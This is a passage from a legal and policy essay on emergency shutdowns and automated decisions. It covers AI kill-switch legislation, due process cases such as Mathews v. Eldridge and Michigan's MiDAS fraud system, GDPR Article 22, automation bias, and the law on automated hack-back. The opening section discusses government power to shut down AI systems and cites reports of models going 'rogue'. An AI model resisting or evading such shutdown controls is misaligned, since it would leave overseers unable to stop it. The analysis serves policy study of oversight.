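In European trading, the firm holds the main kill switch, and the trading venue can step in when the firm cannot act. This arrangement suits the incentives fairly well, because a firm that leaves a faulty program running usually loses its own money. An AI developer, by contrast, may lose revenue by stopping its system, while other people suffer the harm if the system keeps running. A developer in that position will tend to stop too late.

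A government official does not have this conflict of interest but is slower and less well informed. Knight's eventual loss averaged about $10 million for each minute its router ran. At that rate, the loss would have reached $100 million, the bill's figure for economic damage, in about ten minutes. Three senior officials could hardly learn what was happening and consult each other in that time. An order from the Secretary is better suited to an emergency that lasts for days, or to a developer that refuses to act.

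An administration could also misuse the power by threatening to shut down a company it disliked or a service that a foreign country depended on. *House AI kill switch bill unveiled* mentions that other governments are increasingly wary of Washington's apparent control over American models used around the world. A narrow list of triggering events and quick court review after an order would help limit this risk. The daily fine may also be too small to deter the largest developers. A company that earns $10 billion a year from a model takes in about $27 million a day, more than the maximum daily fine for leaving it running.

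### The case for and against mandatory switches

Supporters of mandatory switches say that nobody can build one during the emergency. *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026) quotes Lieu as telling reporters that the government needs a "clear authority and process" for shutting down rogue models. The trading cases strongly support the first point. Knight had a strong financial reason to connect its limits to its router, and Citigroup had years of warnings from its regulator, but neither installed the control that would have protected it. Self-interest was not enough to make these firms act when their own money was at risk, so it is unlikely to be enough for developers whose mistakes mostly hurt other people.

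Opponents can reply that a legal duty did not protect these firms either. Rule 15c3-5 had applied to Knight for a year, and Citigroup was subject to detailed rules on limits and monitoring. A duty to have a switch may also lead to switches that nobody has tested and give the public too much confidence in them. It might discourage developers from publishing model weights, which many researchers and small companies use, because a developer cannot promise to stop copies it does not control. Any switch could also be activated by mistake and cut off people who depend on the system.

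These are good reasons to require more than a button, but they do little to support having no requirement. A developer that runs a powerful model on computers it controls should be able to stop it, and the burden of maintaining that ability is small compared with the harm that could result from lacking it. The duties that Knight neglected are more useful: automatic limits that act in seconds, regular tests, and written instructions telling staff when to disconnect a system before they understand what is wrong with it. Incident reports would help set those limits. Moran introduced a separate bill in June 2026 that would require developers to report safety incidents, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026).

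The case for letting the government order a shutdown is less clear, because it depends on how well officials would use that power, and there is no record to judge by. Under the SEC's reading of Rule 15c3-5, a regulator can punish a firm for a badly designed limit before any harm occurs. But an official using an emergency power must judge the particular case, usually with less information than the developer has.

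## When a human must review the action and when review afterwards is enough

An official who shuts down an AI system in an emergency acts first and hears objections later. American courts have allowed governments to act before hearing objections for more than a century, under conditions that also make sense for automated actions.

In October 1906, Chicago health inspectors ordered a cold storage company to hand over for destruction 47 barrels of poultry they considered rotten. A city ordinance required inspectors to seize and destroy such food at once, without giving the owner a hearing. The company replied that the poultry was sound and would keep for three months, long enough for a court to decide. It relied on the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids states to take property without due process of law, meaning roughly notice and a fair hearing.

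The U.S. Supreme Court's *North American Cold Storage Company v. City of Chicago* (1908) upheld an ordinance that let city inspectors destroy unfit food without a hearing first. The Court reasoned that bad food can kill people, and that somebody would have had to guard the food during a hearing that might drag on. But the inspectors' opinion did not bind the owner, who could sue afterwards. The people who had destroyed the food would then be liable, even for an honest mistake, unless they proved to a jury that it was unfit to eat.

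The rule for spring guns is similar, because the owner's liability depends on who the intruder actually was. The company's lawyer objected that destroying the poultry would also destroy the evidence. Losing the evidence is a real problem, but it hurts the inspectors more than the company, because the inspectors have to prove their case. If the operator of an automated defence had the same burden of proof, it would have a strong reason to keep good logs.

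The Court let the legislature decide what counts as an emergency and did not consider whether these particular barrels of poultry required urgent action. It required only that the owner get a hearing afterwards. Even in an emergency, then, the owner is usually still entitled to a hearing. A later hearing is useful only if the owner can recover something through it, and in 1908 the owner could recover the value of the poultry.

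### The three factors in *Mathews v. Eldridge*

Most government decisions are less urgent than dealing with rotten food. In 1972, a state agency reviewed George Eldridge's disability benefits, wrote to say that he seemed to have recovered, and invited him to reply. His payments then stopped. He could have a full hearing only afterwards, and a decision took more than a year.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) found this procedure sufficient. To decide how much process a person must get before losing something, a court considers:

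- what the person stands to lose;
- the risk of a mistake under the current procedure, and how far extra safeguards would reduce it;
- the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

This resembles Judge Hand's formula for negligence, with the extra safeguard as the precaution. Eldridge would receive back pay if he won, so he stood to lose only the use of the money in the meantime. Disability benefits also did not depend on financial need. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Court had required a hearing before benefits were cut off, but that case concerned welfare recipients, who might have nothing to live on while they waited. Justice Brennan, dissenting, pointed out that Eldridge's family had lost their house and furniture and were sleeping in one bed.

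The parties disagreed about how often the agency was wrong, with figures ranging from 3.3 to 58.6 per cent. The high figure counted only cases that people had pursued to a hearing. The rate across all denials was 12.2 per cent, or 3.3 per cent excluding mistakes that the agency had corrected at an earlier stage, typically within two months. The Court gave these numbers limited weight because claimants could submit new evidence on appeal.

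It also said that due process rules depend on the risk of error across cases in general, "not the rare exceptions". That approach suits automated systems well because people can count a system's mistakes, even though they can't question it about a particular decision.

### How Michigan's software found fraud

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, which looked for people who had cheated to get benefits. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* calls it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It followed fixed decision rules:

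1. The software compared what people had told the agency with what their employers reported, and flagged any discrepancy.
2. It sent a questionnaire by post or to an online account, and allowed 14 days for replies on paper and 10 for replies online.
3. If no answer came, it recorded a finding of deliberate fraud. Some multiple-choice answers had the same result, even if the person wrote that the mistake was unintentional.
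4. It demanded the overpaid benefits plus a penalty of two to four times that amount.
5. If the person did not appeal within 30 days, it began collection, first by intercepting tax refunds. The agency could then take part of the person's wages.

Many of the flags came from averaging quarterly wages. Suppose a worker earns $7,800 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses her job, and truthfully reports no income for the other seven weeks. Her employer reports only the quarterly total. Averaged over 13 weeks, that total comes to $600 a week, so she appears to have hidden $600 in each of the seven weeks. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), averaged wages were involved in 72 per cent of the findings the agency had reversed by then.

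The Associated Press (2017) reported that a first review overturned 20,965 of 22,427 fraud findings made by computer, or 93 per cent. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives a fuller count, in which reviewers reversed 85 per cent of 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone. So about 15 per cent were correct, whereas Microsoft aims for 99 per cent when its software isolates a computer.

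In most of the reversed cases, people had been overpaid but had not meant to cheat. The software was therefore much better at finding overpayments than at finding fraud. It could not judge intent, although the penalty depended on intent. Patti Jo Cahoo never answered her questionnaire, and the agency charged her $7,095 for overpaid benefits and a $28,380 penalty.

The *Mathews* factors clearly favor human review before the agency acted. If an examiner cost $50 an hour and needed half an hour to check a finding, each check would have cost $25. Checking all 40,195 findings would have taken about 20,000 hours, or roughly six full-time staff over the 22 months that the feature ran. If checking prevented a wrongful finding in only one case in ten, and each wrongful finding cost its victim $3,000, it would have averted an average of $300 of harm per case. The agency also could not plead an emergency,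 since many of the people it accused had stopped claiming benefits long before.

### What the courts did about it

Cahoo and others sued state officials and the contractors who helped build the system. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), the Sixth Circuit let a due process claim go ahead. Taking the allegations as true, the court held that any reasonable official would have known that the state could not cut off benefits and seize money in this way, even if a computer had started the process.

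Four years later, the same court ruled for the two supervisors still in the case. Its opinion, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc* (FindLaw), gave them qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they broke clearly established law. Only four claimants remained by then, and the evidence showed that the agency had not cut off benefits that any of them were still receiving. The agency had sent them notices and offered appeals months or years before it took any money. The court did not decide whether the notices were good enough.

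The claimants said the loss occurred when the computer recorded a finding of fraud, because the notice already imposed a penalty. The court said it occurred when the money was taken, because the finding did not become final for 30 days. In the court's view, an automated finding is more like an accusation, and a proper hearing before collection can make up for the lack of human judgment at the start.

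That is sensible if people know about the accusation. Another claimant, Kristen Mendyk, had moved, and the notices went to her old address. She admitted that she should have updated it. But the post office had returned several of the agency's letters, and the agency still collected nearly $6,000 from her. A returned letter would have been a good trigger for human review.

A separate case succeeded against the state itself. Grant Bauserman appealed on time against a demand for $19,910, but the agency took his tax refund before resolving the appeal. It later accepted that he had done nothing wrong and returned the money. In the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), four of the seven judges held that people can claim damages from the state for violating their rights under the Michigan constitution, unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch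 of government or that branch provides an adequate remedy. Justice Viviano objected that only the legislature may create such a claim. The Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) announced final approval of a $20 million settlement.

*Bauserman* matters because immunity can leave someone who wins a later hearing without compensation. Michigan's supervisors, unlike the Chicago inspectors, did not have to pay if they were wrong.

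The agency had switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015, after staff warned that the system was finding fraud too often. The next month, a federal official told the agency that it had to investigate and give the person a chance to reply before finding fraud, and that such a finding "may not be made by an automated system", according to a 2021 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. Michigan later banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer. A human must therefore review this kind of decision before it takes effect.

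### Article 22 of the GDPR

Due process restrains governments, but Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, also covers private companies. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. If a bank's software freezes a customer's account without human review, the decision would usually qualify because the customer loses access to their money.

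Article 22 lets a company automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person get a human to intervene, give their side and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own safeguards, and the regulation's preamble gives monitoring for fraud and tax evasion as an example of what such a law may authorise. Because of these exceptions, Article 22 often works as a right to review afterwards, rather than a ban, in defences against fraud.

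It also covers only decisions about people. It applies to the customer with the frozen account, but probably not to a patient hurt because software disconnected a hospital server, since that decision was about a machine.

A company might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar problem in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a score for someone who was then refused a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency would not owe the applicant an explanation under these rules, and the lender might not know how the score was produced. The same reasoning could apply to a vendor that sells fraud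 scores to banks.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR to list the cases in which automated decisions are allowed, instead of starting from a right not to face them. The new text would also confirm that a company can use the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision. This proposal is separate from the changes to the AI Act that took effect in July 2026.

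Britain has gone further and generally allows companies to make significant decisions by automated means, under rules in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 that came into force in February 2026. Companies must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. The older, stricter rules still apply mainly to sensitive data, such as health records. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement", and a purely formal approval does not count as such involvement.

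The EU's Digital Services Act requires human involvement once a user complains. An online platform may use software alone to remove a post or suspend an account. The user then has at least six months to complain, and under Article 20(6) the platform must decide the complaint under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff, not solely by automated means. Most small firms are exempt. This is reasonable for a service that blocks millions of spam posts, since nobody will want nearly all of them restored. Its weak point is the word "supervision", since one employee could nominally supervise thousands of complaints a day.

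### What a trader can do about a halt or a cancelled trade

A seller who loses money because a circuit breaker stopped trading is unlikely to recover it by suing an American exchange. Exchanges regulate their own markets under the SEC's oversight, and courts give them absolute immunity from private damages claims over their regulatory acts. In *DL Capital Group v. Nasdaq* (2005), Nasdaq had halted trading in a stock after a sudden fall and later cancelled trades in it. A federal appeals court held that the immunity covered both the cancellation and the way Nasdaq announced it, even if the plaintiff alleged fraud.

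The immunity does not cover an exchange's commercial activities. When Facebook first sold shares to the public in May 2012, a software fault at Nasdaq delayed the opening and left traders unsure whether their orders had gone through. A federal judge held in 2013 that Nasdaq was immune from claims over its decision not to halt trading, but not from claims over how it had designed, tested and promoted its software. In 2017, an appeals court refused immunity to exchanges accused of selling fast data feeds and other services that favoured high-speed traders.

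The Facebook ruling separates the emergency decision from the engineering done before it, much as negligence law does. A trader who wants a mistaken trade cancelled or upheld normally has to use the exchange's own procedure. A broker usually has 30 minutes to request a review, and can appeal within the exchange and then to the SEC.

### The London nickel trades of March 2022

The London Metal Exchange (LME) cancelled about $12 billion of nickel trades on 8 March 2022. People, not software, made that decision, but the litigation that followed shows what English courts expect of decision-makers who have no time to consult.

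The price of nickel had been rising since Russia invaded Ukraine. That morning, it more than doubled in a few hours, to above $100,000 a tonne. The exchange suspended trading at 8:15 a.m. and announced around noon that it was cancelling all the day's trades. Its chief executive had concluded that the market was disorderly and that prices no longer reflected the physical market. If the trades had stood, the exchange's clearing house would have had to demand almost $20 billion in extra collateral, which several members might have been unable to pay.

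Elliott, a hedge fund, said the cancellation had cost it about $456 million, and the trading firm Jane Street claimed about $15 million. British law protects exchanges from damages for regulatory acts done in good faith, unless the act breaches human rights. The two firms therefore argued that the exchange had acted unlawfully and interfered with their possessions.

The High Court rejected the claims in 2023, and the Court of Appeal dismissed Elliott's appeal in 2024. The courts held that the exchange's published rules allowed it to cancel trades, and that it had used this power rationally and for a proper purpose. Fairness did not require it to invite comments from the traders first, mainly because it had to decide within hours. The courts judged its inquiries by what was practical that morning. They also examined its reasons, so a decision-maker still needs reasons for an urgent decision.

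The FCA was less forgiving about the hours before the decision, and in March 2025 it fined the exchange about £9.2 million. Only relatively junior staff had been on duty overnight, and the exchange had not properly trained them to recognise a disorderly market. They widened and then suspended the automatic price bands that were slowing the price rise, without understanding what the bands were for. The urgency of that morning did not excuse the poor training, because the exchange had had months or years to train its night staff.

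### What makes a review real

Michigan's figures show that involving a person can achieve little. In another 22,589 cases, the computer flagged suspected fraud and referred the case to an investigator. Reviewers later reversed 44 per cent of those fraud findings. That rate is still terrible, although it is much lower than the 85 per cent for findings made by the computer alone, and the two groups of cases may have differed. One likely reason it was so high is that staff who made fraud findings applied the same decision rules as the computer. Human review adds little when the reviewer must follow those rules.

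A reviewer needs authority to disagree with the software. One of Michigan's contractors had recommended that examiners review the software's proposed decisions, which would have been an improvement. But the contractor also suggested that examiners should need a manager's approval only when they disagreed, which would have given busy examiners a reason to agree.

The time a reviewer spends matters just as much. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims with the help of an automated system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is too little time to examine the particular case.

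The reviewer also needs information that the software did not have. Someone who sees only the quarterly wage total will make the same mistake as MiDAS, whereas a phone call to the employer would settle the matter. When Uber dismissed several drivers for suspected fraud, it said its staff had reviewed the cases, but in 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court found the staff's part little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what qualifications the staff had, and nobody had interviewed the drivers before dismissing them.

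Even a reviewer with all of these may trust the machine too much. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast scans using suggestions supposedly from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20 per cent when it was wrong, compared with 82 and 46 per cent for the very experienced. Wrong suggestions therefore often misled even radiologists with good reason to trust their own judgement, though the sample was small and radiologists may be more careful in a clinic than in an experiment.

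If reviewers of security alerts behaved similarly, the effect would be large. Suppose software takes 1,000 actions and 50 are mistakes. Reviewers who catch 20 per cent of the mistakes leave 40 uncorrected, while reviewers who catch 46 per cent leave 27. If a company describes both groups only as "human oversight", a court learns very little about how many mistakes go uncorrected.

Some remedies take little effort. Reviewers can record their own view before they see the software's output, and managers can insert known mistakes to check whether anyone notices. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, the people who oversee a high-risk system are also expected to stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output. In *Enterprise Liability for Human-AI-Decisions*, Mayrhofer (2025) argues that the company itself has a duty to address this problem. Under German law, a business must select, instruct and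 supervise its staff with care, and much the same applies to its machines. It must also coordinate the two, as far as is possible and reasonable. The duty has to cover excessive distrust of the software as well, because a reviewer who dismisses correct alarms will miss threats.

### Harm that a later review can undo

Review afterwards works best when most of the harm from a false activation builds up over time. The total harm can be written as *F* + *rt*, where *F* is the immediate damage, *r* is the further damage per day and *t* is the number of days until someone corrects the mistake. A faster review shortens *t*, so it reduces *rt* but not *F*.

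Suppose a wrongly frozen bank account costs its owner $20 immediately and $50 a day after that. The harm is $70 if a person reviews the freeze after one day, and $1,520 if the review takes 30 days. Nearly all of that larger harm comes from the delay, so a law that allows automatic freezes should concentrate on how quickly the customer can reach someone with the power to lift one. If a security robot breaks a visitor's leg, nearly all of the harm is immediate. Even an excellent review the next morning can't undo the injury, though it may help the visitor get compensation and prevent the next injury.

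The comparison must also include missed threats. Banks often cannot recover a payment once a thief has received it, so wrongly freezing an account may be easier to reverse than missing a theft. That is a strong argument for acting automatically and reviewing soon afterwards. British rules have followed this approach since October 2024 by giving payment firms up to 72 extra hours to investigate a payment they have reasonable grounds to suspect is fraudulent.

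The daily harm grows over time, however. Someone whose account is frozen for two days may have to borrow money for food, and after two months she may lose her flat. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) describes people who lost homes and vehicles because of MiDAS's errors. Michigan could refund the money it had taken, with more than $20.8 million due back by August 2017, but a refund does not reverse a foreclosure. *Mathews* is least convincing on this point, because it treated back pay as a nearly full remedy for a family that had already lost its house. The deadline for review should fall before the harm becomes permanent, which for a frozen account probably means before the next rent payment is due.

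## Automated defence of computer networks

The law on network defence depends heavily on where the effects of a response fall. This is because, unlike a bank that can unfreeze an account it froze by mistake, a company whose security software disables a computer on somebody else's network usually cannot repair the damage and may not even know whose computer it was.

Raghavan, Engelking and Tang (2026), in *Cyber Offense*, give American companies the rule of thumb that defensive actions inside their own networks are generally lawful, and that legal risk begins when those actions affect systems outside them.

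### What the American hacking statute allows

The main American law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), section 1030 of title 18 of the United States Code. Its two most relevant offences here are obtaining information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, and intentionally causing damage without authorisation by knowingly sending code or commands. The Act protects almost any computer connected to the internet, including many abroad. Damage includes any impairment of a system's availability, so flooding a server with traffic until nobody can use it counts.

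| Response | Where its effects fall | Position under the CFAA |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking traffic or isolating a machine | The defender's network | Lawful |
| A decoy that records what an intruder does | The defender's network | Generally lawful |
| A marked file that reports back when opened | The defender's network, then perhaps the thief's computer | Lawful inside the network, doubtful outside it |
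| Scanning the attacker's network | Other people's computers | Possibly an offence |
| Taking back data, flooding a server or sending malware | Other people's computers | An offence |

A network's owner can authorise software to shut down the owner's machines, so the isolation at QNET raised no question under the Act. Blocking an outside address is also legally safe, because the firewall discards the incoming traffic and changes nothing on the sender's computer. An honest customer who is blocked may have a contract claim, but not a hacking claim.

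A decoy, or honeypot, is a system that looks valuable but has no real use. Honest employees have little reason to open a fake payroll server, so most people who do are probably intruders. The defender may record the intruder's address, location and browser details. Raghavan and colleagues warn that installing software on the intruder's device to log keystrokes or take screenshots could break the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and wiretapping laws.

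The marked file, or canary token, is the least certain case. Suppose a thief copies a file of customer records and opens it at home, and the file sends his internet address to the company. The company could argue that it sent nothing to the thief, because he took the file and opened it himself. A prosecutor could reply that the company planned for its code to run on a computer it had no permission to use. Raghavan and colleagues say only that continued reporting after the theft "could violate the CFAA".

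A second statute, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, lets companies monitor their own networks and take defensive measures there. It does not authorize operations against an attacker's equipment. A company that finds a flaw in an attacker's ransomware may use the flaw to recover its own files, but would break the CFAA by using it to enter the attacker's servers.

### Why self-defence does not cover hack-back

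The CFAA contains no exception for victims who hack back. A defendant could ask a court to recognise a necessity defence, but in *United States v. Oakland Cannabis Buyers' Cooperative* (2001) the US Supreme Court called it an open question whether federal courts may ever do so when the statute does not provide one. Prosecutors have seldom, if ever, charged a company for hacking back, so courts have had little occasion to consider the question.

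The older privileges also apply poorly to cyberattacks. Self-defence protects people from bodily harm, which most cyberattacks do not threaten. A landowner may use reasonable force to remove a trespasser, but may not follow the trespasser home and destroy his tools. The law sometimes lets an owner chase a thief and take back stolen goods, but deleting one copy of stolen data achieves little if the thief has made another.

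Supporters of hack-back have a better analogy in nuisance law. In some circumstances a person may enter a neighbour's land to stop a serious nuisance, such as a fire or a leak, even if the neighbour did not cause it. A hijacked computer that sends out attacks resembles a leaking pipe. However, someone who enters to stop a leak can see the pipe and the house, and must normally warn the neighbour first if there is time. An automated counterstrike is launched without anyone seeing the computer it targets or warning the owner.

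According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Representative Tom Graves of Georgia introduced the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act in 2017 and again in 2019, and it failed both times. The Act, the best-known bill in favour of hack-back, would have given companies a defence to prosecution under the CFAA for some measures outside their networks, and would have expressly permitted certain marked files. It excluded measures that recklessly caused physical injury or threatened public safety, and it would not have stopped an injured American from suing.

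### A counterstrike against a hijacked hospital server

Suppose an attacker hijacks a hospital's drug-chart server and uses it to attack an online shop. The shop's software detects the attack and automatically sends commands that disable the server. This stops the attack, but the hospital also loses its drug charts, and a patient receives the wrong dose.

Defensive software can correctly identify the machine that sent an attack and still strike back at someone other than the attacker, because attackers routinely work through other people's computers, including company servers, university networks and home devices. Suppose the software is 95 per cent sure that it has found the sending machine, and 70 of every 100 machines that send such attacks are hijacked. The chance that a counterstrike will hit a machine belonging to the attacker is then 0.95 × 0.30, or about 29 per cent. Even perfect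 detection would raise this only to 30 per cent, because the other 70 per cent of sending machines belong to someone else.

**Necessity.** The shop could have blocked the server's address at its own firewall. That would have protected only the shop, and the attacker would soon have returned from another address. Disabling one hijacked server is also a temporary fix, however, since the attacker can hijack another. Disabling the machines that control the attack would achieve more, but they are harder to find, and a company that finds them can ask a court for help.

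In 2020 Microsoft obtained an emergency court order and disabled the addresses of servers that controlled Trickbot, a network of hijacked computers. Google more recently used court orders to take down dozens of internet domains belonging to IPIDEA, which routed traffic through people's home connections. A judge examines each case before the company acts, although usually without hearing from the other side. Mistakes still occur, as in 2014, when Microsoft used an order to take control of domains belonging to No-IP, a company whose service some criminals used, and cut off many of its innocent customers. But No-IP knew who had acted and under what order, and it got its domains back within days.

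**Proportionality.** Suppose blocking the address averts most of the shop's loss, and the counterstrike saves a further $100,000. If disabling an innocent owner's server causes $2 million of harm on average, and 70 per cent of the targets are innocent, the expected harm is $1.4 million. The counterstrike would be worthwhile only if the chance of hitting an innocent owner were below 5 per cent. This is a variant of the threshold formula for the hospital's trigger, but here the shop gets the whole benefit while strangers suffer nearly all the harm from its mistakes. The shop's software also cannot detect from outside whether a server holds drug charts or holiday photographs, so it cannot adjust its response to the harm.

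Suppose a shop's automated defence disables a machine that is attacking it, and the machine belongs to an innocent owner. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a person who suffers damage or loss from an offence sue for compensation. The claimant normally has to show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year, but not if the offence impaired somebody's medical treatment. The shop could not easily deny intent, because it meant to disable the machine that was attacking it. It was mistaken about who owned the machine, but the Act does not require a defendant to know that.

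The patient and the hospital could also bring ordinary tort claims. Under section 85 of the second Restatement, the absent owner of a spring gun bears the risk that the visitor is harmless, and a court might well treat the shop the same way. The shop might have to pay even if it successfully pleaded necessity. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), a crew kept their ship tied to a dock during a violent storm. The Minnesota Supreme Court accepted that this was prudent, but made the shipowner pay for the damage to the dock.

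The shop's best argument may be that the hospital let the attacker in by leaving an old flaw unrepaired. That could reduce the hospital's damages, but it does not help much against the patient, who controlled neither computer.

### The memorandum of 12 August 2026

On 12 August 2026 President Trump ordered the creation of a programme in which private companies would take part in cyber operations against foreign criminals. American consumers reported losing more than $20.8 billion to cyber-enabled crime in 2025, according to *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime*, a White House fact sheet published with the order.

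The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime*, the memorandum itself, covers two kinds of operation. In a surveillance operation, participants secretly enter a computer system to collect information. In an effects operation, they manipulate, disrupt or destroy systems or data. Both would be crimes if a company carried them out alone. The programme is to work roughly like this:

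1. A company passes checks on its technical ability, security and staff, and signs a contract with the Department of Justice or the Department of Homeland Security. The department may demand a bond of at least $1 million, which the company loses if it breaks the contract.
2. The company gathers information about threats from other businesses or public agencies, and proposes an operation.
3. Two executive directors, one from each department, coordinate with each other. They must review every operations package and give written approval and direction "before action may be taken".
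4. The operation goes ahead on behalf of the federal government and under its supervision.
5. If the company discovers that the operation has gone beyond what the directors approved, for instance by hitting a computer in the United States, it must stop, limit the consequences and report immediately.

The two directors may not approve an operation that produces a "Critical Outcome", meaning one that is likely to cause death or serious injury, or to amount to a use of force or armed attack under international law. The text does not say whether a more senior official could approve such an operation, so it is narrower than the outright ban that some summaries describe.

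The programme also relies on federal control to comply with the CFAA. The Act does not prohibit "lawfully authorized investigative, protective, or intelligence activity" by law enforcement agencies. The memorandum describes the programme in very similar words and requires compliance with section 1030. A company acting outside the programme gets no new protection.

It is unclear how much the companies themselves will do. ComplexDiscovery, a news site on legal technology, points out that one passage describes companies conducting operations, while another refers to operations by the departments' personnel. A company that only plans an operation faces much less legal risk under the CFAA than one that enters a foreign computer.

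### What written approval means for automatic hack-back

Microsoft's software isolated the QNET workstation in 128 seconds. Two officials in different departments could not review a written proposal, coordinate and reply in that time. The memorandum therefore rules out the shop's counterstrike, in which software picks a target in response to an attack that has just arrived.

The text leaves room for some automation. The directors could perhaps approve a package in which software disables five named servers whenever they come online. Nobody would decide the exact moment, but people would already have examined each target. The text also directs the National Coordination Center, which runs the programme, to use automation to streamline the work where appropriate. It does not specify whether one approval could let software select its own targets within a category. Such an approval would meet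 the signature requirement but defeat much of its purpose.

The duty to stop begins when the company "discovers" that something has gone wrong, but a program that disables 200 servers in a second may finish before anyone discovers a problem. The operating procedures could limit how many machines a program may affect before a person checks the results, much as a trading firm limits its orders.

The directors had 60 days, until 11 October, to establish those procedures. Four days after the deadline, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* that the administration was laying the groundwork for the programme, but that payment and protections for participating companies were still unresolved. No public version of the procedures seems to have appeared since. The memorandum does not require one, and parts of the procedures must follow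 a classified annex. The directors' first report on the programme is due in February 2027, but it goes to White House officials, not the public.

The missing details matter greatly to someone in the hospital's position. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Expanding Cyber Capabilities Against Transnational Crime* asks how confident officials must be that a target is what it appears to be, what they will do when criminals share a server with legitimate users, and who will pay when an approved operation damages somebody else's system. If officials knew that a server held drug charts, they would probably recognise a risk of serious injury and have to refuse the operation. The rule is much less useful if they think the server belongs to a criminal gang.

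### Automatic hack-back between states

A hijacked server is often in another country, so a counterstrike may also break international law. Under the memorandum, officials are to assume that a foreign criminal group is neither part of a government nor wholly under its direction unless "clear intelligence" establishes the connection. This assumption helps the programme move quickly but will sometimes be wrong. Steptoe's *Private Sector Hackers* notes that senior officials in some countries protect criminal groups, and raises the question of when such a group should count as state-controlled. It also raises the possibility of escalation, which could harm companies that took no part in the programme.

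Haataja (2024), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force*, examined this problem for the Australian Army's research centre. He treats autonomous cyber software as a tool that people control in advance, however sophisticated it is. Whether a state uses it lawfully generally depends on the nature and extent of its effects. A firewall that protects a state's own networks raises no difficulty. If the software causes effects in another state, its use may break one or more of these rules:

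- *The ban on the use of force.* Lawyers usually compare the scale and effects of a cyber operation with those of a physical one. Wiping one office server would hardly qualify, but a counterstrike that disabled a hospital's equipment and killed patients might.
- *Non-intervention.* A state may not coerce another in matters that the other is entitled to decide for itself, such as its elections. Few automatic counterstrikes would do this.
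- *Sovereignty.* Governments disagree here. France regards some intrusions into its computer systems as violations of its sovereignty, while Britain has said that there is no separate rule against cyber operations that fall short of intervention.

Under the UN Charter, a state can use force in self-defence only in response to an armed attack. The response must also be necessary and proportionate. Most ransomware and espionage is far less serious than an armed attack, so a state that answers an ordinary intrusion with force breaks the law, however quickly it had to act.

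A state can sometimes respond to a less serious wrong with countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts meant to make another state stop its own unlawful conduct. The defender must identify a responsible state, and an attack's passage through a server in a state's territory is not enough to show that the state is responsible. Much like the absent owner of a spring gun, a state taking countermeasures bears the risk of being mistaken. The UN's International Law Commission says in its commentary on state responsibility that such a state "acts at its peril" if it is wrong about whether the other state broke the law.

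An automatic system would therefore have to judge how serious the incoming attack was, who was responsible and what effects the response would have abroad. Haataja thinks autonomous attacks are easier to keep within the law than automatic hack-backs, because the people who plan an attack generally know its expected effects in advance. This seems right, since planners can study a chosen target for months, whereas the designers of a hack-back system do not know which computer it will strike.

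A state is responsible for the conduct of private parties who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. If an operation approved under the American programme hits a hospital abroad, the US government will therefore find it hard to blame the company that carried it out.

### Four principles for defence at machine speed

Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026), in *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, a paper in the Balsillie Papers series, want governments to agree on principles for defensive systems that choose their own responses. Their example is an electricity grid whose software has to isolate a compromised substation within milliseconds to prevent a wider failure. They call the difference between that speed and the speed of human authorisation a "governance latency gap". They propose four principles:

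- Designers set firm limits on what the system may do by itself.
- Defined thresholds require a human to take over.
- The system keeps records from which people can reconstruct its decisions.
- Operators and governments coordinate across borders.

In the grid example, the system may isolate part of the computer network, reroute traffic and block outside addresses. It needs a person's authorisation to operate physical switches or change the equipment that protects the power lines. This limit is sensible because reconnecting a computer is easier than recovering from a blackout. The authors acknowledge that fully autonomous systems of this kind are still largely conceptual, and that grid operators already impose similar restrictions.

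Coordination across borders is the hardest principle to apply, because a defence that must act within a few milliseconds leaves no time to consult a neighbouring country's grid operator. The operators in both countries can agree beforehand which connections either may cut and how soon it must tell the other, as the American stock and futures exchanges have done for trading halts.

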